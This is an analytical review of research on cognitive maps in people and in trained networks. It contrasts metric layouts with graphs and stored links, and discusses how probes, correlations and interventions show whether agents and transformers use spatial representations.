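Virtual reality allows a stronger test. In one experiment that Peer and colleagues describe, participants explored a maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved them to another part of the maze. The views at both ends matched, so participants could not see that they had jumped. They learned to find their way around, and many noticed nothing odd, even though no flat map could represent the maze. This is good evidence that people can navigate without a consistent metric layout, but weaker evidence that they normally do. Participants may have assumed the maze was ordinary and blamed any confusion on inattention.

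Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, argue for a labelled graph in ordinary environments. After exploring freely, their participants most often reached targets by routes they had not travelled before, so they had not simply memorised routes. They also typically took the shortest metric route, even when a longer one was topologically equivalent, so they knew more than which places connect. A metric layout would also explain these results. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* points out that the labels on a graph could become so accurate that tasks such as pointing to an unseen object cannot distinguish the graph from a Euclidean map.

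Peer and colleagues conclude that the two forms can coexist in the same person. They describe a former London taxi driver with hippocampal damage who could still follow main roads through a virtual London but tended to get lost when a route required side streets. He may have kept a graph of the main places and roads after losing a more detailed map.

### A metric layout learned from images

Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, looked for a metric layout in a network that receives only images. They built a world of 40 by 65 lattice units in Minecraft, with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. A search algorithm moved an agent between random positions, and the network learned to predict the next image from the preceding ones, without coordinates or a record of the agent's moves.

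For comparison, they trained an autoencoder on images from the same world. An autoencoder compresses its input into a latent vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. Its architecture was similar to the predictive network's, but the autoencoder processed each image separately.

Gornet and Thomson trained further networks to decode the agent's position from the latent vectors. More than 80% of the errors were below 7.3 lattice units for the predictive network, and below 13.1 for the autoencoder. They then compared latent distances with Euclidean distances in the world, for pairs of moments at most 100 time steps apart, by fitting a curve:

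latent distance = α log(physical distance) + β.

The predictive network's latent distances agreed with the fitted curve at r = 0.827. This value isn't comparable with Manir and Oates's 0.90, which measures agreement with a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, increasing the separation from 1 unit to 2 changes the latent distance about 14 times as much as increasing it from 20 to 21. Such a layout keeps distances in the right order but is far from isometric, and a little noise would hide differences between long distances.

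Gornet and Thomson also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of their relation. The mutual information between latent and physical distance was 0.627 bits in the predictive network and 0.227 bits in the autoencoder. It was 0.911 bits for the agent's true positions blurred by about two lattice units.

These are good results for a network that was never given a position. But pairs at most 100 steps apart mainly test the local layout, not whether the network places opposite ends of the world correctly. Moments close together in time also share many input images, which could make their latent vectors similar even without training. Running the same image sequences through an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the match comes from this overlap.

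The river allows another test, which Gornet and Thomson's comparison with Euclidean distance does not include. Two spots on opposite banks can be close in a straight line but far apart by way of the bridge. The layout is metric in the ordinary sense if their latent vectors are close, and reflects routes if the vectors are far apart. If the vectors are close, linking each place to its nearest latent neighbours would produce a misleading graph, with connections straight across the water.

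A linear probe suits a metric layout well, and Gornet and Thomson used a version of one. They turned each latent vector into a list of which units were strongly active, then trained a linear decoder to predict the displacement from one place to another from the difference between their lists. Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to decoding both positions and subtracting. The predicted direction was off by 30.6 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing, and the distance by 7.9 units. An agent could use such an estimate to head for a goal, but here the search algorithm chose every route, so the experiment doesn't show that the network can navigate.

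### Two identical red rooms

Gornet and Thomson then built a circular corridor through five rooms, coloured red, green, red, blue and yellow in clockwise order. The two red rooms looked identical, but the predictive network told them apart. Its decoded positions were off by 0.07 lattice units on average, compared with 5.0 for the autoencoder. Its latent distances again agreed with a logarithmic curve, at 0.827 compared with 0.288 for the autoencoder.

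They prove that no autoencoder of this kind could have succeeded. Let f(x) be the image seen at place x, and suppose that two different places, x₁ and x₂, give the same image, so f(x₁) = f(x₂). A decoder d that recovered every position would need d(f(x₁)) = x₁ and d(f(x₂)) = x₂, so it would have to give two different outputs for the same input. Compressing the image into a latent vector first makes no difference.

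Gornet and Thomson conclude that predictive coding is necessary to recover such a map, but the proof does not support this because it applies to any system that receives one image at a time, whatever its training objective. The predictive network had a different objective from the autoencoder and also received earlier images. In the corridor, remembering the previous room is enough to tell the two red rooms apart, because someone walking clockwise enters one from yellow and the other from green. An autoencoder that had to compress and reconstruct whole sequences of images could also tell them apart. Comparing one with the predictive network would show what prediction adds to memory.

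Kojima and Ikegami (2022), in *Organization of a Latent Space Structure in VAE/GAN Trained by Navigation Data*, tested roughly the opposite combination, prediction without memory. Their network received a single image from a walk around a figure-of-eight maze and predicted the image up to 30 steps later. Its latent distances matched the distances between the predicted images better than those between the input images. Prediction had therefore changed the geometry, but Kojima and Ikegami compared that geometry with differences between images rather than distances between places. Gornet and Thomson's proof implies that this network could not separate two places that look identical, even though it predicts.

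### How a clone-structured graph separates them

A table of which colour follows which has the same problem with the corridor as the autoencoder. The next room clockwise from a red room is sometimes green and sometimes blue, so the table gives each a probability of one half. According to the table, yellow, red, blue is therefore a likely sequence, although no clockwise walk produces it.

A clone-structured graph avoids this by using a separate hidden state, or clone, for each red room. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, proposed it as a model of the hippocampus. With two clones for red, R1 and R2, a clockwise walk through the corridor becomes

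yellow → R1 → green → R2 → blue → yellow.

An agent that wakes up in a red room gives R1 and R2 a probability of one half each. If it moves clockwise and sees green, it must have been in R1. If it moves clockwise again, it must be in R2, although the room looks the same as the one where it started. At every step, the model updates the probability b of each state j as follows:

new b(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) · T(i, a, j) if j is a clone of what the agent now observes, and 0 otherwise.

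Here T(i, a, j) is the learned probability that action a leads from state i to state j.

The designers set only the maximum number of clones. The model learns the transition probabilities from a walk, without labels that distinguish the two red rooms. George and colleagues trained it with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which clone was active at each moment of the walk and changing the transition probabilities to fit those estimates. Training favours separate clones for the two red rooms because they make the observed walk more probable.

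In one test, a room had 48 places but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model recovered the room's layout, with a few redundant states. It received the actions as arbitrary numbers, with no indication of direction. In another test, the model learned from separate walks in two rooms that shared a patch of floor. It correctly joined the rooms into a single graph, even though one of them contained a second patch that looked just like the shared one. Large empty rooms were harder. In a room of 9 by 11 places with distinct observations only near the walls, the model could not distinguish a few places in the middle.

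The model plans by fixing the current and goal states and inferring the actions that connect them. Because it learns transitions separately for each place, it can also represent a wall, which TEM's general rule about moves cannot. In a new kind of room, however, it cannot predict across a link until it has crossed it, whereas TEM can predict across links it has never used.

### Scoring a recovered graph

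In July 2026, *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* presented a version trained by gradient descent, so the graph can learn together with an image-processing network. The environment is a grid with a digit in each cell, and each visit to a cell shows a new handwritten image of its digit. The image network sorts the images into a few types, and the clone graph learns from the sequence of types and actions.

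To score the result, the researchers assigned each hidden state to the place where it was most often active during a new walk. They then converted transitions between states into edges between places. Precision is the share of recovered edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the model recovered. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

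Recall was 1.00 everywhere, but the number of false edges depended heavily on which transitions the researchers counted. The "all transitions" column includes every transition with a learned probability above 0.01. The "path only" column includes transitions that made up more than 0.2% of the steps in the model's most likely sequence of states.

| Environment | Places | F1, all transitions | F1, path only | State purity | Action accuracy |
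|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with four digits | 16 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Walled corridors | 19 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Room with identical interior | 36 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In the two overlapping rooms, precision was only 0.16 when every transition counted, or about five false edges for each real one. The researchers treat these weak transitions as noise because the agent never takes them, and they use the path-only score as their main result.

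That score tests the stored graph only indirectly. A real walk crosses only real connections, so if the model tracks the agent's position correctly, the edges along its path will be right whatever other transitions it has stored. A device that reported the true position at every step and stored no connections would also score 1.00. The score is still some evidence of learning, because a model needs reasonably good transitions to keep track of its position among identical cells. Action accuracy tests the stored graph more directly. For each place and action, it compares the most probable next place under the learned transitions with the true one. The high values in the last column are therefore the best evidence that the model had learned the connections.

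State purity is the share of moments at which the agent was in the place assigned to the active state. A model that used a new state at every moment would score 1.00 without learning anything about which moments belong to the same place, so purity is informative only alongside the number of states per place. Here, a typical place had 1.5 to 1.7 states, so the high purity did not come from using far too many.

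These environments are small and static, and the researchers set the number of clones by hand. For the room with the identical interior, they gave the repeated digit 20 clones and every other digit 4, a choice that relied on some advance knowledge of the room.

### Links that models join when asked

A system could also store relations separately and combine them only when answering a question. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that language models mostly do this. Their tasks concern kinship, orderings and other abstract relations. Each prompt states two relations among three people or things, and the model answers a question about them. Three of the 14 settings order places along a line, such as from east to west, but none involves walls, routes or a second dimension.

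Qin and colleagues studied 11 models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones could usually infer the unstated relation. To find out how, the researchers combined activations from two prompts:

- Control: Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Donor: Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the control and her sister in the donor. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the final words of the control, "has daughter Carol", with its activations for the same words in the donor. The two sets of activations can differ only because of the text before these words.

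If the model had given Carol a location in a family tree as it read, the replacement would carry that location over, and the model should answer as if Carol were Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, it would join that link to the control's link between Alice and Beth and still conclude that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In most settings and models, the answers generally matched the control.

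There were exceptions, mainly with family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts, Gemma 3 27B followed the donor on some questions and the control on others, even though the activations were the same. The replacement also disrupted its answer about how Beth and Carol were related, although both prompts stated the same relation. A stored location for Carol would explain that error better than a stored link. Qin and colleagues suspect that both kinds of information are present, but they don't know what determines which one a model uses.

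The test is also less decisive for the three spatial settings. Suppose the control puts the library east of the museum and the museum east of the station. Reversing the first relation for the donor leaves the order of the library and the station undetermined, so a model with stored locations should answer "Unknown". But the models did not reliably give that answer even when it was correct. One of the other settings avoids this problem by stating exact age differences, so going one year older and then one year younger leads back to the same age. A spatial setting could likewise say that the museum is exactly one block east of the library.

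Qin and colleagues call the stored structure graph-like, with good reason, because the models represented Beth as the same person in both sentences. But the models mostly lacked a code for Carol that already included her relation to Alice. A clone-structured graph also has to work out multi-step routes when it plans, but during training it has joined its experiences into a lasting set of places, whereas the language models held their links in temporary activations for a single prompt.

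Interventions of this kind suit separate links because they test how the model itself combines them, whereas a probe can be misleading. In Llama 3.1 70B, activations at the second relation word ("daughter") depended on both relations in the prompt, while those at "Carol" seemed to depend mainly on the latest one. A probe at the relation word might therefore decode how Carol is related to Alice, even when the model answers by joining the two links.

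### Geometry that depends on the task

The same type of network can develop different forms of cognitive map in different environments. In *Adaptive Geometry of Cognitive Maps Governs Behavior*, a conference abstract from Ruhr University Bochum, Recalde (2026) describes an agent with a memory, trained by reinforcement learning to navigate to remembered goals. Recalde compares the similarities between the agent's internal states with those expected under several simple models.

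In open fields, the geometry of the states was close to Euclidean. As the environment became more structured, the states split into groups that reflected connectivity more than physical distance. When the agent had to remember a cue, the states were organised mainly by the context the cue indicated. If this is right, a researcher who tests an agent only in an open field could wrongly conclude that it always represents places by their coordinates.

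Recalde also reports that the geometry caused the agent's behaviour. When the environment changed without any distinctive cue, the agent kept navigating as if nothing had changed and made systematic errors. These errors suggest that the agent relied on what it had learned about the layout, but they are weaker evidence that the geometry itself mattered, because an agent with a stored list of links would make similar errors. The abstract gives no numbers, so the strength of these effects is unclear.

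### What a low distance correlation means

A low latent-distance correlation is most informative when the hypothesis is a metric layout. It then casts doubt on the layout but does not rule it out. The coordinates may occupy only a few latent dimensions, where a linear probe could still find them, or the code may repeat at regular intervals, like the clock hands in the earlier corridor example.

If the network has a graph, a low correlation may not be evidence of a poor map. In the clone-structured model of the corridor, an agent that is certain of its position has a latent vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two different vectors of this kind are √2 apart, whether the rooms are adjacent or on opposite sides of the circle. Because the latent distances don't vary, the correlation is undefined, even though the graph is perfect.

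Uncertainty makes the distances vary, but not in a way that reflects how near the rooms are. An agent that cannot tell which red room it is in has a vector halfway between R1 and R2. Averaging over such moments would bring the two red rooms closer together because they look alike. A researcher should instead count the steps between states in the learned graph and compare those counts with path distances.

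A model that stores links separately may have no set of place vectors to compare. Even when every item has a vector, the distances between vectors can be hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues found that the activations for a person are roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part for the person's role in the structure. The distance between "Alice" and "Carol" therefore depends partly on the two names, which have nothing to do with the family tree. Averaging the activations for each role over many prompts with different names would remove most of this effect. Even if the correlation then stayed low, the model might still answer every question correctly by joining links.

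One network can also contain more than one form. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025) trained 20 recurrent agents on 8-by-8 grids that changed on every trial. At each step, the agent could choose either a direction or one of the neighbouring objects, which appeared in random order. The agents chose directions 73% of the time but tended to choose objects when next to a landmark or the goal, and people behaved similarly.

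Lan and colleagues then identified the ten units in each agent that best predicted its direction choices and the ten that best predicted its object choices. In a PCA plot of one agent, the direction units were arranged like the grid once the agent had encountered a landmark. The object units separated landmarks from other places but had no apparent spatial arrangement, so their latent-distance correlation would probably be low. Yet disabling either group made the agents take longer to reach the goal than disabling ten units that predicted neither kind of choice. A correlation over all the units would mix the two groups, and a low value for the object units alone would not mean that the agent didn't need them.

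## Whether the network uses its map

In Lan and colleagues' agents, units with no apparent spatial arrangement mattered for reaching the goal. Conversely, a network can contain a well-arranged map that has no effect on where it goes. To test whether a map has an effect, a researcher has to change the latent vectors and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Why decoding and correlation cannot show use

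Latent-distance correlations, t-SNE pictures and probes use only the latent vectors and the true positions. Replacing all the later layers with ones that ignore position would therefore not change their results.

Suppose an agent in a corridor has a latent vector that contains its position x twice, so that h₁ = h₂ = x. The later layers compare h₂ with the goal to choose a direction, and ignore h₁. A probe with a small penalty on its weights will use both numbers equally:

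x̂ = (h₁ + h₂) / 2.

Adding 4 to either h₁ or h₂ moves the decoded position by two cells. The change to h₁ doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but the change to h₂ may make it turn round. Intervening therefore shows which number the agent uses, which can't be determined from the decoded position alone.

Spies and colleagues note that researchers in an earlier study of maze-solving transformers could decode the maze's connections with linear probes but struggled to change the network's behaviour by altering the representations the probes had found.

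The simplest intervention is to damage part of the latent vector. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent with occasional rewards to solve randomly generated mazes. Disturbing the most informative dimensions of its activity made the agent navigate much worse. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found that switching off certain individual neurons greatly changed the behaviour of agents with cameras.

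Such results show that behaviour depends on the damaged part, but that part may not be a map. The same units may also control turning or stopping. Damage may also produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, which could cause errors whatever the units encode. Comparing the results with those from random damage of the same size helps to check for this second problem.

An edit to the network's internal state is better evidence if it changes the agent's behavior in a way predicted beforehand. In the nine-room building described earlier, a researcher could edit an agent's latent vector to represent one door as locked. An agent that uses its map should then take the three-move route around that door, even though the door is open. Few random disturbances would produce exactly that detour.

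### The problem of the inner reader

*Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* (Guest and Martin, 2025) raises a more basic objection to talk of inner maps. A paper map helps a traveller because the traveller can read it. If an inner map is supposed to explain how a brain navigates, something in the brain must read the map. If that reader has to understand space, its understanding needs explaining too, perhaps by another map with another reader, without end. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who wrote that a recipe for cake cannot list a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients.

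Guest and Martin argue that the scientist, rather than the network, is usually the one reading the map. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, so a researcher could decode the weather from the brick, but few people would conclude that the brick represents the weather. They think matching structure is no better as evidence. If activity in someone's brain were organised like their home, with knives closer to forks than to bedsheets, that would show that a map is possible but not how the brain makes or uses it.

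They are right about correlations, and a linear probe is a reader that the researcher has added. But the regress stops if the reader is a computation too simple to need any understanding of space. In the corridor example, the reader only compares two numbers. In TEM, it multiplies the current structural code by stored ones. To help find such a reader in a trained network, a researcher can edit the map, then restore the original activations in one later component at a time. If restoring a component also restores the original route, the effect of the edit passes through that component.

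This reply is largely compatible with Guest and Martin's recommendations. They do not insist that scientists abandon cognitive maps, but want theories to specify the mechanism that produces and uses them. An intervention that changes an agent's route meets only part of this demand, because it shows that some later computation depends on the structure but not how that computation turns the structure into a route.

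### Moving a memory between blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues transplanted agents' memories to study whether the agents use their maps. Their blind agents succeeded in 95.1% of trials in new houses, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, averaged over trials, with failures counted as zero. For comparison, they wrote a program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits, and they gave it the better direction, left or right, each time. The program always reached the goal, but its efficiency was 46%.

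The agents need their memory. When the researchers limited it to the latest observation, success fell to almost zero. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

To find out what the memory contains, the researchers let an agent reach its goal and then copied its final memory into a second blind agent. The second agent had the same start and goal as the first, and its efficiency was 85.0%. Neither agent had trained in the house, so anything the second one knew about it at the start came from the copied memory.

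The memory contributed only about 13 points of the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%, since second agents that started with an empty memory still reached about 72%. They led the first agent partly because the researchers left out the 5% of trials in which the first agent failed. Without those trials, the first agent's efficiency would have been about 66%.

The researchers also moved an untrained network along the trained agent's path and transplanted the untrained network's memory. This worked no better than an empty memory, so the 13 points come from something the trained agent had learned to store.

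Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to use this memory to draw the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They decoded free space because the agent had to infer it from where it had managed to move and where it had bumped into something. Decoding the agent's position would prove little, since position was an input at every step. They scored the drawings by overlap, which is the area shared by the drawn and true free space divided by the total area the two cover. Overlap averaged 32.5% for memories from trained networks and 12.5% for memories from untrained networks that had received the same positions. If the drawn and true areas are equal in size, these scores mean that they share about half and about a fifth of their area, respectively.

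Some of this accuracy came from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. It could have learned this pattern from the houses it was trained on. But the untrained agents' memories went through the same kind of decoder, so the gap between 32.5% and 12.5% is good evidence that the trained agents learned to store information about free space.

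It is less clear that the memory is a map rather than a route with the detours removed. The second agents saved distance mainly by leaving out the first agent's detours. Of 216 trips the researchers checked by hand, 62% contained at least one loop, and the loops averaged about 8 metres. The second agents also went through places the first agent had not visited, which Wijmans and colleagues count as shortcuts. But on trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent was on average only 0.32 metres from the first agent's path, little more than one step. The researchers do not report this distance for agents with an empty memory, which would also stray from that path.

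The memory was equally useful for the return trip. This fits either a map or a short list of turning points, since the second agent always knows its own position and could follow a list in both directions. The memory also contained less about detours than about the rest of the route, which fits a list slightly better. Sending the second agent to a third place in the house, or closing a door on the remembered route, would help distinguish the two.

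In another test, the researchers removed the second agent's position input and gave the agent extra rewards during training. The agent could still complete many trips of up to five metres, so the memory can support navigation by itself over short distances.

Guest and Martin's objection also applies to the transplant. The researchers had trained the second agent to navigate with such memories, so the experiment shows that the memory contains information that helps with navigation, but not that the first agent used it. Intervening on the first agent would test this more directly. For example, a linear classifier using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers could detect with 96% accuracy whether the agent had collided with something. Disabling those ten numbers would show whether the agent needs them to follow walls.

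### Agents with cameras

Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that can see. A transplant could not help much because these agents already took nearly the shortest path. The floor plans gave conflicting results. Untrained memories scored slightly higher than trained ones on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but trained memories scored higher on a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%). The researchers suspect that sighted agents can succeed with simpler strategies, since a camera shows which way is clear.

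*Learning with a Mole* (2023) starts from the same idea and tries to make the simpler strategies insufficient. During training, a blind second agent has to navigate using the sighted agent's memory, so the memory must include the information a camera would otherwise supply. The method does not train the memory to reconstruct the scene, so a floor plan decoded from it would not necessarily show how useful the memory is.

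*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) later examined how sighted agents use their memory to hold parts of the scene's structure. It found evidence in that memory of somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon. Such plans could help an agent navigate even if its memory contained no map of the whole building.

### Random walks and shortest paths

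In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared how different training data affect the same architecture. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on text descriptions of 4-by-4 grids. Every cell had a random two-letter name that changed with each text, so a model had to work out the layout from moves such as "aq EAST px".

The foraging model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The Hamiltonian model received a Hamiltonian path, which is a walk that visits every cell exactly once, through all 16 cells. It then received a start and a goal, and learned to produce a shortest path between them. The hybrid model was a copy of the Hamiltonian model, trained further on shortest-path problems that began with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

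In the foraging model, a linear probe recovered the cells' coordinates better with each layer. Its R², the share of variation in position it explained, rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to about 0.93 in layer 8. An R² of 0.93 on a 4-by-4 grid corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 cells in each coordinate. Baumgartner and colleagues do not report the score for an untrained network.

They also found that the probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04, and concluded that the model has a Cartesian coordinate system. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional latent space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

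To find out at which layer the model stops needing the list of moves, the researchers chose a layer and erased from its input the latent vectors of all direction words except the latest. They left the cell names intact. The model then had to complete a loop, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the cell where it began. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, erasing the direction words before an early layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while erasing them at layer 8 or later left accuracy at 100%.

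The model had therefore transferred the information it needed from the direction words to other vectors by layer 8. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as the point where its map becomes self-sufficient, and the probe's peak in the same layer supports this reading. But the model may have computed the answer by then and stored it in the vector for the latest direction word, which the researchers left intact. In that case, the later layers would need neither the moves nor a map. Shifting a cell's vector along one of the probe's coordinate directions would be a better test. If the model uses those coordinates, its answer should change to a different cell.

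In another experiment, which came closer to an edit, the researchers replaced the layer 1 output for a direction word in one text with the output for a different direction word from another text. In 97.4% of trials, the model named the cell that lay in the substituted direction from its current cell. The later layers can therefore combine a direction from one grid with a position in another. However, replacing the vector at such an early layer is not very different from replacing the word itself, so the result is better evidence of how the model represents moves than of how it uses its map.

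The foraging model's last layers also bear on the question of an inner reader. In layers 11 and 12, the cells were no longer arranged like the grid but grouped by which moves were possible from them. The four central cells were together, and each corner was separate. A plausible explanation is that these layers turn position into a choice of moves. A latent-distance correlation measured there would be low, even though the model was predicting well.

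### How the shortest-path models failed

The Hamiltonian model solved every problem of the kind it was trained on but none in which the first walk had a different length. On 5-by-5 grids, it found only 3.6% of paths between opposite edges, which require four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4-by-4 grid allows. The hybrid model handled walks of 10 to 50 steps and found 78% of the edge-to-edge paths, but only 28.6% of paths longer than six moves, the maximum in its training data. The foraging model's predictions on 5-by-5 grids were 98.3% accurate, but each prediction only had to continue a walk by one valid step, which is much easier than finding a whole route.

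The complete failure with other walk lengths may have little to do with maps. GPT-2 learns a separate code for each position in the text, and the start and goal were always at the same positions in the Hamiltonian model's training data. Moving them could be enough to make the model fail.

A PCA plot of the Hamiltonian model put cells that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid in nearly the same position. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a fragile shortcut that exploits symmetry in the training walks. But a model that always finds the right path must distinguish those cells, so the difference probably lies in directions that the plot leaves out.

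Erasing the direction words also had a different effect on both shortest-path models, whose accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer instead of jumping suddenly. The researchers conclude that these models keep retracing the moves instead of building a map. But they tested the foraging model on loops and the other two on shortest paths, so the difference may come from the tasks. A model that has to write out a whole route may need to use the original walk more often, even if it has stored a map.

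Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their grids and model are small, that they do not know what happens in the middle layers, and that they have not explained the mechanism behind the shortest-path models' failures. Their claim that these models use a fundamentally different algorithm is therefore best treated as a hypothesis.

### Switching connections on and off

Spies and colleagues edited a network's record of individual connections between maze cells. Their two transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, read a maze as a list of these connections separated by semicolons. In the first layer, some attention heads copy information about each connection's two cells into the vector at the semicolon that follows, where later layers could find it.

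To isolate this information, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a latent vector as a sum of features:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ.

Each feature f is a fixed direction. The autoencoder had about 2,000 features for latent vectors of 512 numbers, and only 20 to 30 of the strengths a were nonzero for any given vector. Replacing the original vectors with these sums did not change the transformers' behaviour, so the features had captured the information that the later layers used.

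Terry had one feature for each connection in the maze. Stan had two for each, a general feature active for all connections and one specific to that connection. This may explain why editing with linear probes failed in the earlier study. A probe's direction for one connection would also include the general feature, so editing along that direction would disturb other connections too.

The researchers then switched features on or off in 200 examples per connection. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. An intervention succeeded if the transformer's path fitted the altered maze.

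Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases, even though the researchers switched on only the specific feature and did so at semicolons that belonged to other connections. All removals failed in Stan because the test mazes had one more connection than the mazes in its training data, and Stan could not solve mazes with such long descriptions even when its features were left unchanged.

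Spies and colleagues suggest that the transformers rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't. A simpler explanation may be that the text still lists a removed connection, so later layers might recover it from the vectors for the two cells. When a connection is added, the text has no entry that contradicts it.

The successful additions are good evidence that the transformers use their maps. They also resemble Tolman's shortcut test, because if a maze has no loops and all its cells are already joined, any added connection creates a loop and may open a shorter route. The transformers had trained only on mazes without loops, yet they could follow a connection that existed only in their latent vectors.

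### Which alternatives the experiments exclude

| | Wijmans and colleagues | Baumgartner and colleagues | Spies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | The starting memory of a second agent | Earlier direction words, erased at one layer | The feature for one connection |
| What followed | Efficiency 13 points higher than with empty memory | No loss of accuracy from layer 8 on | Paths that fitted the altered maze, more often for additions |
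| Alternative excluded | Any recurrent memory would help, even an untrained one | The last layers retrace the list of moves | The features are an unused by-product |
| Alternative remaining | A list of turning points | An answer already worked out by layer 8 | Separate links with no overall layout |

Spies and colleagues provide the best evidence that a network uses its own spatial structure, because they edited that structure without changing the layers that read it. By contrast, Wijmans and colleagues trained a new reader, and Baumgartner and colleagues deleted the moves rather than the map.

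But Spies and colleagues edited a set of connections, which has no distances between places, so a latent-distance correlation might not detect it at all. These connections may be more like the separately stored links in language models than like a metric layout. None of the three experiments changes the distances between latent vectors to see whether the route also changes, so none shows that a network navigates by the geometry that Manir and Oates measured.

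### Exploration, goals and shortcuts

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages maps and that training on goals encourages narrower strategies. This makes sense because a random walk can turn at any moment and return to a familiar cell by a new route. To predict that cell's name whatever the route, a model must represent how the cell relates to the others. A model that only has to produce shortest paths doesn't need to represent relations that don't affect those paths.

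Other work suggests the same. Kong and colleagues' agent could plan routes using what it had learned from random exploration. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents in a simulated version of a standard rat experiment. The results suggest that an agent may only need to know its direction when the goal never moves, but that its position may matter more when it has to explore within a trial.

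Even so, the conclusion rests on few cases, and the main comparison is not quite fair. The shortest-path models received feedback only on the path they produced, which averaged about four cells, while the foraging model received feedback on all 120 steps of every walk. The foraging model also received about five times as much feedback as the Hamiltonian model (240 million steps against 48 million), even though it went through its million grids only twice and the Hamiltonian model went through its own twelve times. The foraging model may have developed a better map simply because it received more feedback.

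Training a network to pursue goals does not prevent it from storing spatial structure and using it. Spies and colleagues trained transformers to find paths to a target, and the transformers developed a record of the maze that affected their routes. Li and Liu's agent and Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, which also learned by pursuing goals, are further examples.

The variety of the training environments may matter more. Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents goals in both experiments. The agents trained in a single house failed everywhere else, while those trained in hundreds of houses learned to store information about free space in new ones. Varied environments were not enough for the Hamiltonian model, which trained on a million grids but always received the same kind of walk.

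A simpler explanation, close to what Wijmans and colleagues suggest, is that networks learn maps when easier strategies fail. Random walks through changing grids rule out many of those strategies, as does navigating an unfamiliar house without vision. A network with a camera can do well enough by reacting to its current view that it has less to gain from a map. In *Teaching Agents how to Map (2021)*, a sighted agent without a built-in map succeeded in 16.7% of trials when trained on an ordinary reward. Extra training signals about space raised this to 43.0%, so the agent could learn useful spatial information that it had not learned from the reward alone.

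To test this account, researchers would need to train the same network on the same mazes with equal amounts of feedback, and separately vary whether it explores or pursues goals and whether a strategy that takes little computation is available. They could then edit one connection in each trained network and compare how often the route changes to match the edit.
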